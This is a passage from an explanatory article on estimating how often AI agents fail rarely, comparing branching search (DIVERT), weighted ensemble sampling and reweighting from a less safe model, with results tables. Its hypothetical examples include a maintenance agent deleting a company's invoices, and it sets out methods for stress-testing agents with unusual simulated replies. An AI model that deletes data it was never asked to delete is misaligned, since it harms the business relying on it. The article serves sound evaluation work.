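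| Full runs per task | Branches per task | Total tokens | Failures per 100,000 tokens | Tasks with at least one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 715,000 | 16.4 | 40 |
| 2 | 2 | 658,000 | 18.4 | 40 |
| 6 | 0 | 1.1 million | 15.2 | 40 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.0 million | 18.2 | 43 |

With about a million tokens, branching exposed failures on three more tasks than full runs did. Part of the gain in failures per token comes from not regenerating the start of each conversation. The simulated customer may also have caused some of the failures. In a later check on the airline tasks, a language model judged that about 25% of the branched messages missed the purpose of the task, compared with 28% of the ordinary simulated messages.

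None of these figures is a failure rate, because DIVERT chooses where to branch and picks unusual replies on purpose, without recording how likely each one was. Suppose the company runs its maintenance agent eight times without a failure, then adds four branches in which the administrator answers the agent's question oddly. The agent deletes the invoices in two of them. Two failures in 12 trajectories is 17%, but if real administrators give such answers in one run in 1,000, this adds only about 0.05 percentage points to the failure rate.

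An estimate would need branches that continue in the ordinary way, as they do in splitting, with weights for the starting points. Nakash and colleagues also tested branches in which the simulated customer carried on as usual, though without weights. Averaged over the three sets of tasks, with 12 trajectories per task, these branches exposed failures on 75 tasks, compared with 78 for full runs started afresh and 81 for the complete method. Unusual replies help a search for as many different failures as possible, but they distort an estimate unless the tester knows their probabilities.

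A failure that such a search finds can still be the starting point for an estimate. The airline could check its records for how often customers without insurance claim to have a confirmation number, then sample the agent's response to that claim a few hundred times to see how often it fails. Multiplying the two rates gives an estimate of how often this particular failure happens.

### Routes to failure that the method misses

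All of these methods require a person or a model to have some idea of how the failure happens. Suppose the maintenance agent destroys the invoices in one run in a million by opening their folder and deleting it, and in ten runs in a million through the clean-up script. A tester who defines the four stages around the folder will get an estimate of one in a million with a small margin of error, when the true rate is eleven in a million.

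Weighted ensemble sampling still gives the right estimate on average here, because the runs that use the script stay in the sample. But if the grouping gives them no extra copies, most estimates will contain no deletion by script, and a few will be far too high. Liu and colleagues show that keeping such runs helps when the tester's definition of failure changes. They loosened the definition of a toxic story until it covered more than six times as many stories, then re-estimated the rate from the samples they already had. The best weighted ensemble estimates were within 2% of the plain sampling estimate. Two methods that had learned to produce stories meeting the stricter definition gave rates about 60% too low.

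A less safe model may also fail in different ways from the model under test. Reichherzer and colleagues had direct samples of the real failures, so for several coding tasks they checked what share of those failures used programs that also appeared among the less safe mixture's failures.

| Directly measured rate | Share of real failures also found in the mixture | Extrapolated rate ÷ measured rate | Reweighted rate ÷ measured rate |
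|---|---|---|---|
| 12 in 100,000 | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 10 in 100,000 | 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
| 8 in 100,000 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 390 in 100,000 | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 19 in 100,000 | 97% | 1.88 | 1.08 |

When the mixture wrote nearly all the same failing programs, reweighting was accurate. When it didn't, the reweighted rate was as much as 77 times too low, or 11 times too high when a single rare failure appeared with a large weight. Extrapolation did better in those cases, but was still about eight times too low on one task and five times too high on another. A tester without direct measurements wouldn't know which of these cases applied.

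DIVERT's search is narrower because it changes only what the customer writes. Nakash and colleagues leave changes to tool results and the environment to future work. A failure that begins when a command times out or a file changes during the run can therefore turn up only by chance.

Ordinary runs can put an upper limit on how much these methods have missed, because they include every route in proportion to how often it occurs. If the company has 30,000 clean runs, the failure rate across all routes is probably below one in 10,000. If splitting gives a rate of one in a million for the known route, unknown routes could still add nearly a hundred times as much. More splitting on the known route won't narrow that gap. Searching for new routes can raise the one-in-a-million estimate, but only more ordinary runs can lower the one-in-10,000 limit.
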